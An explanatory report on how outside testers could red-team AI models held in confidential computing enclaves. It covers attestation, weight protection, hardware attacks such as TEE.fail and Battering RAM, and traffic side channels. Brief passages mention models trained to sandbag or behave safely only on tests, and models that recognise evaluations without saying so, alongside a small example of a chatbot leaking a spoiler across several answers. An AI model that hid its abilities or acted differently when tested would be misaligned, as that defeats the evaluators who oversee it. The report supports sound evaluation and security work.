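# Human red-teaming of AI models held in confidential computing environments

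## Red-teaming a model that its owner will not hand over

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI model misbehave or show a dangerous ability, so that the people responsible for it learn of the weakness before others do. AI developers do much of this themselves. They also invite outsiders, such as specialist firms, non-profit groups and government institutes, because a company under commercial pressure can overlook faults in its own product.

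Outside testers need some way to use the model, but its owner may refuse to hand it over, and is likely to refuse most firmly if the testers work for a competitor or a rival government. Confidential computing may make testing possible anyway. It runs a program in hardware that keeps the program's data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. Human testers could send prompts to a model running inside such hardware without receiving a copy of it.

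The model owner is the company or state whose model is being tested. The evaluator is the outside body that does the testing, and its testers are the people at the keyboard. The host owns or runs the machines, and may be a cloud company with no other interest in the test.

### What red-teamers do

Outside evaluators check whether a model could help someone build a weapon or mount a cyberattack, whether it behaves deceptively, whether its safeguards hold against people trying to bypass them, and how much practical help it would give a malicious user. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence think tank RUSI, sets out these checks.

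Much of this work relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that evaluators put to every model in the same way. Their main attraction is that scores are easy to compare across models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark of 600 questions, in October 2026 with a US government testing centre, and has run about 30 models through it. The best models got roughly 67% right.

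The US standards institute NIST warns that security tests have to keep changing, because real attackers look for new attacks and fit them to the target. Human red-teamers work the same way. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a NIST pilot programme with seven AI applications from five organisations and three levels of testing: model testing, red-teaming and field testing. NIST defines model testing as confirming the abilities that a developer claims for its application, and field testing as observing the effects of ordinary use, whereas red-teamers look for failures.

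One of the ARIA scenarios was called "TV Spoilers", and an invented example based on it shows how a human tester can find a failure that a fixed benchmark can miss. Suppose a broadcaster offers a chat assistant that may discuss a drama series but must not reveal who dies in it. A tester asks who dies. The assistant refuses, adding that an answer would spoil the wedding episode, though she had not mentioned a wedding. She had planned to reword her question ten ways, but instead she asks who attends the wedding and then who appears in the next episode. One wedding guest is missing from the second list. The assistant has revealed the death although no single answer broke the rule, and a benchmark containing only her first question would have recorded a pass.

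In adaptive probing, the tester chooses each new prompt based on the model's earlier answers. This is most of what a person adds to a stored list of questions. It also makes the results harder to compare, because another tester might have ignored an answer that the first one followed up on.

### The model, the hardware and the levels of access

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who copies them has the model. In confidential computing, a program runs in a protected area of the computer called an enclave. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops, so a host who removed and examined the memory chips would find only scrambled data.

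Attestation lets outsiders check what software an enclave is running without having to take the host's word for it. It is a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the exact software. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the steps. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. As the enclave loads its software, the chip computes a fingerprint of each layer and signs the result. An outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, compares the fingerprints with those of the software she agreed to, and sends her data only if they match.

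The guarantee has limits. Attestation confirms that the approved software is running, even if that software contains a leak. The scheme also assumes that the host and the chip's manufacturer will not collude against the user. Finally, an enclave cannot stop a tester from remembering what she reads on her screen.

A session is one continuous period in which a tester exchanges messages with the model, and its transcript is the full record of prompts and answers.

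Evaluators commonly distinguish three levels of access:

- Black-box access lets an evaluator send prompts and read the answers, with no view of the model's inner workings.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as the probability that the model gives to each possible next word.
- White-box access opens the whole model to examination, including its weights and the signals that pass through it as it computes an answer.

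The line between grey-box and white-box access is not quite settled. Hurel and colleagues classify the ability to retrain a model on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, whereas Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count it as white-box. A human tester who converses with a model needs only black-box access, but it matters which version she talks to. The owner can offer the public version or one without the usual refusals, and the latter gives a better idea of what the model could do if misused.

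### What each side wants to hide

The owner's main worry is that someone will steal the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) relies on figures that put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and a thief would get such a model for almost nothing. The thief could also ignore any limits the owner had placed on its use. The owner has other secrets to protect too, including the model's internal design, the training methods and data, and how the safeguards work, which would interest anyone hoping to defeat them.

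An owner can lose some of a model's commercial value without losing its weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator with grey-box access could work out details of a model's size and design from its next-word probabilities. A competitor could also use the model's ordinary answers for distillation, which means training another model on them so that it acquires some of the first model's abilities.

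The evaluator needs to keep the test secret. An owner who knows the questions in advance can "teach to the test", as Harack (2026) puts it in *AI Verification*, and satisfy the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes two ways a developer could do this, by training its model to hide its full ability on particular tasks or to behave safely only on those tasks. Some tests are also dangerous to disclose, because questions that probe a model's knowledge of biological weapons may contain information that nobody should circulate.

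Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in certain Volkswagen cars recognised the official test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and engine running time, and let the emission controls underperform at all other times. An AI developer would hardly need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

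Leaks can do damage even when no one intends to cheat. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked benchmark material. A human red-teamer is also exposed, even though she makes up many of her prompts on the spot, because her methods are reusable. An owner who watched her work could block her particular tricks without fixing the underlying weakness.

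Bucknall and colleagues call this difficulty the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. P_M is what the model owner wants to keep private, and R_E is what the evaluator needs to learn from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is what the owner needs to learn from the evaluator. The problem exists when P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty, meaning that each side needs to know something the other wants to hide. The owner wants to be sure that the testers stay within the agreed bounds and protect its secrets, and the easiest way to be sure is to watch them, even though it does not need to read the test questions themselves.

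Keeping the tests secret also limits how much a model's owner can help the evaluators. After the evaluator now named METR audited one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors succeed if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and two colleagues accept this, but reply that an owner could tell evaluators more about the model instead. Evaluators would then spend some effort rediscovering what the owner already knew, which the three researchers think may be worthwhile to keep the evaluation independent.

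An evaluator can test a model over an ordinary online connection by sending prompts to an interface that the owner runs and receiving the answers. The weights stay on the owner's machines, but the owner can read the prompts. Encrypting them in transit doesn't prevent this, because the owner's server has to decrypt them before the model can use them. An owner can promise to keep no logs, but Bucknall and colleagues question whether an evaluator could verify that the owner had kept the promise. Because of this risk, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and held back the fully private one.

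Sending the weights to the evaluator protects the tests but exposes the model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that high-stakes outside testing used to force a choice between exposing the model and exposing the tests. The choice disappears only where the owner has published the weights, because anyone can then run the model privately on their own machines. One such model is GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that the US government centre CAISI assessed in 2026.

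Online services may also become less revealing. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports OpenAI's November 2026 statement that it was testing private inference, in which a customer's prompt travels encrypted to an enclave at the provider and only the software inside can read it. Providers are developing the same hardware idea to protect their customers' data.

### Rival companies and rival states

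Most of the interest in testing a model that its owner will not release comes from two settings. In the first, a company might let a competitor's staff test its model, or might use an evaluator that also works for its competitors. Charnock and colleagues note that a shared evaluator could unintentionally carry know-how from one client to another. In the second, two states have made an agreement about AI and want to check each other's compliance. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that states may want to evaluate each other's models to confirm, for instance, that capabilities are advancing only slowly.

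The settings differ most in the strength of the likely attacker. Harack, who draws on a longer Oxford study of verification, thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models. He would not rely on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China, because its designers did not have such strong attackers in mind. Scher and Thiergart reached a similar view of existing chips two years earlier. Both parties must also trust the chip manufacturer. The published trials used chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which are all American companies. Two American developers may be content to rely on them, but the Chinese government would be relying on firms within its rival's jurisdiction.

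Companies and states also differ in their remedies and motives. A company can sue a tester who breaks a confidentiality agreement, while a state that catches a foreign tester doing the same has mostly diplomatic means of redress. A company that invites red-teamers generally wants to learn about faults so that it can fix them, even if it would rather the public did not know. A state under inspection may have broken the agreement that the inspection is meant to check, in which case it wants the testers to find nothing.

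### What anyone has tried so far

The published enclave pilots ran tests prepared in advance. In 2024, staff from the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic ran a stored dataset against an open-source stand-in model (OpenMined, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*). In 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners ran confidential prompts against a proprietary Gemini model. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain that used a model with published weights and a workload fixed beforehand.

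Searches of the web, the news and the research literature found no report, as of early December 2026, of live human red-teaming of a rival's model in an enclave. Someone, most likely a government, may have done this without disclosing it. Evidence about how live sessions would go therefore has to come from red-teaming outside enclaves and from enclave trials without red-teamers. Trask and colleagues name larger models, spread over many machines, as their next step. People who know both the red-teaming and the enclave research still disagree about how much freedom testers should have.

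Supporters of approved tests would keep people out of the session and run only code that both sides have agreed to beforehand. Supporters of confined assessors would let people question the model freely in a sealed setting but release only their verdict. Supporters of broad access, including Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), would give trusted outside evaluators deep access to the model and let them choose their methods, while protecting the owner through confidentiality agreements and controls on how evaluators handle sensitive material.

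## How a live test session with a model in an enclave works

A live session would combine steps that mostly exist already in separate systems. In the double-blind pilots, both the owner and the evaluator make checks, and private-inference services let users converse freely with a model. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) discusses private-inference designs that Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil have published.

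*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, is the closest thing to a blueprint for a live test session. It describes a system that can hide the owner's weights from the user, the user's prompts from the owner, and both from the host. Suppose an evaluator uses such a system to let one tester question a company's model, with a cloud company as host.

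### Building and inspecting the software

The program inside the enclave is a loader, which decrypts a model, passes prompts to it and returns the answers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to write the loader so that it works with many models and contains none of the owner's secrets, because anyone with a copy could reverse-engineer it. The owner, the evaluator and the host can then all read the source code and look for ways weights or prompts might leak. A small program is easier to check, so designers leave out remote login, command shells and anything else the model does not need.

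The machine runs a compiled version of the source code, and whoever compiles it could add something that a person reading the source would not see. A reproducible build lets each party check for this by compiling the same source on its own computers. The resulting files should be identical bit for bit, so any mismatch exposes a substitution.

In practice, inspection has fallen short of this. Trask and colleagues report that removing all of Google's proprietary code from the Gemini pilot would have taken too much engineering work, so some of the code stayed closed to inspection. AVERI, the evaluator, knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not reproduce the individual builds of the operating system that Google supplied for the enclave. Nor could anyone inspect the processor's firmware, the lowest layer, because the manufacturers keep it closed.

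Any limits on the session should go into this code. If the loader stops after 200 prompts or three hours, that rule becomes part of the software's fingerprint, and neither side can change it without the other noticing. A limit in a separate settings file is protected this way only if the fingerprint covers that file too. Gloria Z says the security firm Trail of Bits stressed gaps of this sort when it audited WhatsApp's design, and thinks they may be the most likely way for such a system to fail.

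### Starting the enclave and checking it

The host starts the program, and the only special power this gives it is the ability to switch the enclave off. As the enclave starts, it creates a new pair of cryptographic keys and puts the public key in the attestation report that the chip signs. AI models run mostly on graphics processors, or GPUs, which have their own attestation. The main processor and the GPU encrypt the traffic between them.

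The owner and the tester now each send the enclave a new random number, which the signed report must contain. Otherwise, the host could replay an earlier, genuine report while running different software. Each side compares the fingerprints in the report with those from its own build. It also checks that the firmware is recent enough and that the enclave is not in debugging mode, which would let the host observe what it is doing. Neither side needs to rely on the other's verdict. The Gemini pilot was weaker here as well, because a Google service signed and verified the report.

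The enclave still contains no secrets at this point, so a failed check costs the parties nothing but time.

### Releasing the weights

The owner encrypts the weights before the session and can leave them in ordinary cloud storage. It keeps the decryption key on a key server. The enclave sends its attestation report to that server, which checks the report, encrypts the decryption key with the public key in the report, and returns the encrypted key. Only the enclave that produced the report can decrypt that key. The host carries all the traffic and stores the weights but sees both only in encrypted form, and the tester sees neither.

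The security of the weights depends partly on who runs the key server. The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient choice, but a dishonest host could use it to decrypt the weights. An owner who distrusts the host would run the server on its own premises and have to secure it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the server offline except when the model has to load. In a test, this would let the owner decide on which days a session could begin.

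### Connecting the tester and exchanging messages

The tester's terminal uses the public key in the report she has just checked to set up an encrypted channel. This ties the channel to the enclave described in the report. Otherwise the host could show her a genuine report from one machine and connect her to another. Her messages also have to stay encrypted until they are inside the enclave. Some services decrypt a user's messages at the edge of the provider's network and pass them on as plain text, which would let the host read every prompt.

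The tester types a prompt, the loader decrypts it inside the enclave, and the answer returns by the same route. The model's owner can't read the prompt or the answer unless both sides approved a loader that sends the owner a copy. The host can see when each message passes and how big it is.

A model that uses tools may send information out of the enclave, as it does whenever it searches the web. Gloria Z gives the example of an assistant that runs in an enclave but passes its prompts to an outside company's model. The outside company can read all of those prompts even though the hardware works as designed. A red-teaming session would therefore offer no tools, or only ones that run inside the enclave, and the loader would hold the list of permitted tools.

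### Output control and shutdown

In a batch test, the enclave can release only the scores at the end. In a live session, each answer leaves the enclave, so any filter has to act before the tester sees it. The loader could easily cap the length of an answer or withhold the model's next-word probabilities. It is much harder for software to judge whether a paragraph gives away a trade secret.

When the time runs out, the loader stops or the host switches it off, and the chip's memory key disappears. The encrypted weights stay on the host's disks until someone deletes them, and a dishonest host could keep a copy, hoping to decrypt it years later. The owner needs to remove the old loader from the key server's list of approved software. Otherwise, if someone later finds a flaw in that loader, an attacker could restart it, break into it and obtain the weights. The tester keeps anything her terminal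 has saved.

The parties could set limits at almost every stage, although the precedents for doing so are uneven.

| Stage | Limits the parties could enforce | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| Building and inspection | Number of prompts, length of session and list of tools, all written into the loader | The pilots required both sides to approve code. Limits on a human tester are an inference. |
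| Attestation | No session on outdated firmware or with unapproved code | Pilots and commercial services |
| Release of weights | Dates and number of sessions | The Gemini pilot loaded secret weights. Rationing sessions through a key server is an inference. |
| Tester's connection | Which testers may connect | Commercial services offer the encrypted channel. |
| Exchange of messages | Prompt counter, clock and length of answers | Live chat exists commercially, but not with a hostile tester and a secret model. |
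| Output control | Blocked formats or subjects | The pilots controlled the output of batch jobs. Filtering a live test is an inference. |
| Shutdown | A fixed end to the session | Pilots |

### Which model is the tester talking to?

An attestation report includes a hash of the software that starts the enclave, which is a short number that changes if the software changes. The model's weights are loaded later, so the loader has to hash them separately. It then either compares that hash with an agreed value or adds it to the report. The tester cannot reconstruct the weights from the hash.

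She can then be fairly sure that she is talking to one model throughout. The code that both sides inspected contains no function for swapping the weights, and if the host restarted the enclave, the new one would create new keys and her channel would break. She could also ask for a fresh report, with a new random number, at any time. An attacker who broke into the enclave's operating system while it was running could still get around these protections. Gloria Z also warns that if the loader computes the hash before it converts the weights into the compressed form it uses, two models that behave differently could share the same hash.

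None of this shows that the public is using the same model, because an attestation report describes only one running enclave. The owner could load a model modified to behave well in the test, supply its correct hash and serve customers a different one. As Gloria Z points out, the machine's operator could even start a second enclave on the same hardware with another model in it, and neither enclave would be visible from the other.

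One remedy is for the owner to run its public service in enclaves too, so that anyone could compare the hashes. But the hashes could differ even if the owner is honest, because it may compress its model to serve it more cheaply or give testers a version without the usual refusals.

Another remedy is to rerun a random sample of the public service's work with the tested model in an enclave. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats this kind of check as one part of a larger problem. Inspectors would have to confirm that a state has accurately described its declared uses of AI, and separately that it has no undeclared ones. Rerunning the work is also difficult because a model does not always produce exactly the same output from the same input.

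### Physical attacks on enclave hardware

Researchers have published several cheap attacks on enclaves since 2025. Most use an interposer, a small device that sits between a computer's memory modules and their slots, so someone has to open the machine to install it.

The attacks exploit a weakness in how server chips encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same scrambled text, so an eavesdropper who sees that text repeat knows the data has repeated. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers did not have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 MB. When Intel brought enclaves to servers, it raised the limit to 1 TB and gave up the stronger encryption.

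Intel describes WireTap as an attack in which researchers used an interposer only to listen, and built a dictionary that matched encrypted text to the original text. In Battering RAM, researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham actively interfered with memory, using a device that makes two memory addresses lead to the same place. This let them read and write memory that the enclave should have protected. The device cost less than 50 euros. Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory.

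In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the listening attack to DDR5, the newer type of memory. They built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, though earlier researchers had estimated that such a setup would cost about $170,000. They also modified the machine's operating system so that the data they wanted passed through the one memory channel they could observe. An outsider would struggle to attach the equipment and modify the operating system, but a host already controls both the building and the operating system.

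In their most serious result, the team extracted an attestation signing key from an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. The key let them sign false reports for unprotected software. They also presented the attestation of an Nvidia GPU in another computer as their own, which let them run GPU work outside any enclave while appearing to run it inside one. In a red-teaming session, a forged report could cause the owner's key server to send the weights to an unprotected machine. The attacker would not need access to the computer that the parties had agreed to use. A key extracted from any vulnerable machine would be enough, unless the key server also checked which machine sent the request.

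The manufacturers do not promise protection against these physical attacks. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the new research does not change the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD had said much the same about Battering RAM, and that Intel urged customers to guard their machines. Intel has also indicated that it cannot fix the memory encryption of existing processors with a software update. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) concludes that waiting for better hardware is not realistic for now.

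Some attacks need no physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, broke Milan, the first generation of AMD server chips to support the company's current type of enclave. An attacker with full control of the host's software can load their own code onto the chip's security processor and extract the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys. The attacker can then forge a report for any firmware version, including versions that AMD released to fix earlier flaws. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depended on a vulnerability it had already disclosed. Red-teaming sessions should exclude Milan chips, since their reports can no longer show that the firmware is up to date.

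Owners can also reduce the risk by checking where a machine is. Sakurai proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for the identity number of each chip it manages. A key server would then release weights only to chips with a certificate, which blocks a forger who took a key from any other machine. The check takes about five milliseconds on Intel chips. Intel and AMD have comparable schemes for their own products, although AMD's is mainly for cloud companies. All three schemes prove who manages the machine, and they help only if that organisation is honest.

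### When the host is a rival

Certificates of ownership offer no protection when the machine's owner is the suspected attacker, so a host who is also a rival is the hard case. Enclave makers designed their chips to keep out a dishonest administrator and relied on the data centre to prevent physical tampering, but a rival host employs both the administrators and the data centre's guards.

Which side bears the risk depends on who hosts the enclave. If the evaluator's side hosts it, the owner's weights could be stolen. If the owner hosts it, the owner keeps control of its weights, but it could read the tester's prompts, or forge an attestation report and have her question a different model. Owners will probably insist on hosting, because stolen weights can't be recovered. The evaluator then needs some assurance beyond attestation that its findings concern the right model.

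Gloria Z considers every known type of attack a realistic threat when one state inspects another. The inspected state has physical access to the chips. If it also had power over their manufacturer, it would not need that access, because anyone who can certify a chip's keys can produce a valid report without the chip. Some technical proposals do not address physical attacks. *PAL\*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting the properties of large generative models, explicitly excludes attacks in which someone taps the memory or swaps the GPU.

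Physical monitoring fills part of this gap. An interposer is visible and someone must open the server to install it, so cameras, locked cages, seals and inspectors from both sides would make it much harder to install one unnoticed. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters of computers that both sides secure together, and tamper-proof enclosures for servers, both of which still need to be developed. A neutral data centre would go further by taking the machines out of either rival's control.

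Monitoring has to start well before the session, because a host could extract a chip's signing key months earlier, put the machine back together and let the inspectors seal it. The parties could reduce this risk by choosing machines at random from stock that neither had prepared, and by resetting each chip's stored credentials when they install it. Guards and cameras would still not stop an attack that works through software alone, or a manufacturer that keeps copies of its keys.

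### What encrypted chat gives away

A host can learn something from a live session without attacking the hardware. Chat services usually send an answer in pieces as the model generates it. Encryption hides the words but adds only a small constant to the length of each piece, so anyone carrying the traffic can see the sizes of the pieces and the pauses between them. A batch job that returns all its results together reveals little more to the host than their total size and the running time.

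McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested how much the sequence of packet sizes and timings reveals. The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about one sensitive subject, the legality of money laundering. They put each version to a model 100 times and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded the encrypted traffic and trained software to recognise the chosen subject from packet sizes and timings. They kept back a fifth of the phrasings for the final test. They repeated this for 28 commercially available models.

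For 17 of the 28 models, the software scored above 98% on a measure of how well it caught the target conversations while avoiding false alarms. Random guessing would have scored about 50%. Amazon's Nova models, at 71% to 78%, and Google's Gemini models, at 82% to 84%, were the least exposed. McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the subject. For 17 models, an eavesdropper could still pick out between 5% and 20% of the target conversations without any false alarms.

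The experiment covered single questions on one subject, such as "Is money laundering a crime?", and red-teamers write more unusual prompts. In other respects, a test session would be easier to interpret. The eavesdropper would already know that most of the conversations concerned dangerous subjects, so it would not need to find one in 10,000. If the owner is also the host, it can run its own model as often as it likes to produce training data. It could probably also tell a short refusal from a long, helpful answer, and so learn which of the tester's attempts had worked.

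McDonald and Bar Or tried adding random padding, sending several words at a time and inserting dummy packets. Each countermeasure made the attack less effective, but none stopped it. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports a similar result for a related attack, which identifies the model behind the traffic. Rewording the prompts cut that attack's accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. Hiding the sizes and timings of packets uses more bandwidth, adds delay or reduces convenience. A defence also has to disguise the whole pattern, because an attacker can combine several clues.

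*Rate-Distortion Function for Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Defense* (2026) reports that an older padding scheme for web browsing added up to 60% to the traffic, and that a later attack still broke it. The paper also cites a proof that every defence leaves some leakage if the underlying activities are distinguishable to begin with. It is therefore more useful to ask how small the leak can become for a given overhead.

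A red-teaming session has only a few users, so it can hide its traffic more thoroughly than a commercial service can. Suppose the loader pads every answer to 16 kilobytes, enough for a couple of thousand words, and sends it exactly one minute after the prompt. Over three hours the tester could receive at most 180 answers, or only about 3 megabytes. The host would learn little beyond the number of exchanges and how long she took between them, and padding her prompts in the same way would hide their length. The main drawback would be the tester's time, since she would wait a full minute even for a one-line refusal, and a model that reasons at length might need a longer interval.

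### Speed and size

Encryption itself need not slow a session noticeably. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models with protection on and off, on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. With well-configured software, protection reduced a running model's output by about 1% to 3%. With standard, unadapted software, it reduced output by 30% to 40%, largely because the software kept stopping to wait for encrypted transfers. The study measures only speed and assumes the hardware is secure.

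The single-user result is the most relevant to a lone tester. A model with 229 billion weights, spread over all eight GPUs, produced about 173 tokens (words or parts of words) a second without protection and 177 with it. The difference is measurement noise. Protection slowed the model more when many people used it at once and the answers were short, with the slowdown reaching about 14% in one test with 32 simultaneous requests.

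Loading the weights is also quick. The encrypted path into each GPU carries about 10 gigabytes a second, so filling the 183 gigabytes of usable memory on one B200 would take less than 20 seconds if the storage could supply data that fast.

Model size is a more serious limit. The Gemini pilot used a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A machine with eight B200 GPUs has about 1,460 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights needs 2,000 gigabytes if each weight takes two bytes, and 1,000 if each takes one. The owner could therefore compress a very large model to fit on one machine, but if the public version is not compressed in the same way, the tester would again be examining a slightly different model.

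Spreading a model over several machines avoids this but creates other problems. Nvidia's confidential mode blocks the usual direct transfers between a GPU's memory and the network, so the data has to go through the main processor at each end, over the slower encrypted path. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect. They expect a new hardware standard to remove the detour eventually, but the necessary hardware and drivers were not yet available for their system. Slow answers matter less for one tester than for a commercial service. The parties must also check the attestation of each additional machine and guard its casing.

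Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review delayed double-blind testing more than computing did. A loader that works with many models would at least spare the parties from reviewing all of its code again for every test.

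## The case for approved tests with no person in the session

Supporters of approved tests would take the tester out of the session, which removes the need to filter out answers that aren't safe to show her. The evaluator writes a program that asks the model questions and scores the answers. Both sides approve the program, it runs in the enclave, and only the result they agreed to release comes out.

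### Why leave people out

The main argument is that a tester remembers what she sees, whereas an enclave's contents are gone once the host switches it off. After three hours with a rival's model, she may intend never to use what she noticed and still be unable to put it out of her mind when she next works on a similar problem. If no person sees the answers, the owner doesn't have to rely on anyone's promise not to use them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes an ideal in which hardware would guarantee to both parties that each reveals nothing to the other except the final result.

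The owner can also calculate the most that each result could leak. A result with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits. A pass or fail therefore carries at most one bit, and a score in whole percentage points, which has 101 possible values, carries less than seven. A dishonest evaluator could write a program that hides pieces of the weights in the score. But a model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up eight trillion bits, so the program would have to run more than a trillion times to leak all the weights. The padded three-hour chat described earlier could release about 3 megabytes, which is also far too little for the weights but plenty for a description of the model's design.

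Some secrets fit in a single bit, such as whether the owner trained its model on a competitor's answers, so limiting the size of the result cannot protect them. The owner also needs to read the program, or have someone it trusts read it, to see what the result would reveal.

A person in a chat sees only the model's words, whereas a program can record what happens inside the model as it produces them. An owner might allow this deeper access if only a summary of the results leaves the enclave. The evaluator Apollo Research (2026) argues that outsiders increasingly need such access because models can recognise that they are being tested, sometimes without mentioning it in their written reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports wide academic agreement that secure infrastructure can make deeper access possible, but notes that the infrastructure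 now in place falls short of what is possible.

### Two trials of joint approval

The 2024 trial by OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic used public material in place of secrets. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the test data was five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset. The parties wanted to test whether two organisations could agree on a computation and enforce the agreement.

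Each side first prepared a mock version of its material, with the right format and invented contents, so that a researcher could write and debug a test without seeing the real material. The researcher then submitted the code, with policies on what could go in, what could come out and how the program could run. Staff on both sides reviewed and signed these. The model and the questions went to the enclave, encrypted, only after both sides had signed. The enclave ran on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud. It returned the result to the researcher who had proposed the test, and then shut down.

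OpenMined reports that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the data, running the program and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the other 96% of the time preparing the test and agreeing to it. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, say only that the run took under two hours. They also note that Anthropic could read the code that fed the questions to the model, but not the questions themselves. The researcher could see GPT-2's whole design, which the owner of a secret model would want to hide.

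The 2026 evaluations put real secrets into the enclave. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and AVERI tested it on an Intel processor and one H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which concerned weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate set of private prompts to see whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

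The approval procedure had also changed. In 2024 both sides read all the code, but a company's code for running its model can be a trade secret too. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side black out parts of its code. They reason that any such program consists of small standard operations, like adding two arrays of numbers, which reveal nothing about a particular model. Software checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave, so each side can approve code it cannot fully read.

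Some of Google's code stayed outside this check, and a Google service verified the attestation, so AVERI had to rely partly on Google, the company it was testing, to protect its prompts. A government testing a rival's model probably would not accept that.

The general method that Trask and colleagues describe releases only aggregate scores, but in the AVERI test the evaluator's own staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them. Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The pilot had no person in the session, but the graders still read the answers and could remember them, just as live testers could. An approved program could have done the grading, but AVERI would then have had to rely on it to determine which answers were harmful.

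The technical report is good evidence that two organisations will trust such a system with their secrets, but it gives no scores for Gemini and doesn't show how many faults the system finds.

### What a follow-up prompt costs

Getting people to agree was the slow part of both trials. That delay is tolerable for a benchmark, which the parties approve once and can run many times, but it is a much bigger problem for a red-teamer who chooses each question after reading the last answer.

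The tester who got the television chatbot to reveal a character's death needed three prompts. If each prompt had required a new agreement at the 2024 pace, those three would have taken 84 minutes, and she could have asked only six in three hours, assuming the reviewers stayed on the call throughout. If each request had instead gone into a queue at the owner's legal department, she might have waited days for an answer.

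The owner would also see where the tester's questions were heading and could refuse the next one. Beers and Toner point out that OpenMined's system had let owners refuse any question in every deployment so far. They suggest that legislation could require owners to accept important research. Without such a law, an owner could stop the test just as the tester began to suspect a problem, leaving her unable to confirm it.

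The calculation is too pessimistic because one code review could cover many runs. In both trials the owner approved the code without seeing the prompts, so a program that reads its prompts from a sealed file could run again with a new file. At 71 seconds a run, three hours would allow about 150 rounds. A larger model would take longer to load, but it could stay loaded between runs.

This would help the tester only if she could see the answers between runs. Both sides could agree to that too. They could even approve a program that accepts one prompt, returns one answer and repeats this 200 times, which would amount to a live session. The restriction on results, rather than joint approval itself, therefore keeps people out. It also leaves the tester with nothing to follow up.

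A programmer can write some follow-ups in advance. For example, the program could ask again about anything in a refusal that was not in the question, which would have caught the chatbot's stray mention of a wedding. The tester also compared two lists of characters and noticed that one name was missing, but the program would make that comparison only if someone had thought of it beforehand.

### Hiding more and looking deeper

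*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes making approved tests more useful by dropping the owner's review of the test. The auditor and a regulator agree on the code and the questions, and the owner sees neither. The code runs in a sealed-off part of the enclave, where it cannot tamper with anything else, and produces a single aggregate result. The enclave then publishes a signed record that ties this result to the fingerprints of the model and the test.

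The record would also be useful after the test if the owner runs its public service in an enclave too. A customer who gets a dangerous answer can then prove to a regulator which model produced it and what score that model had.

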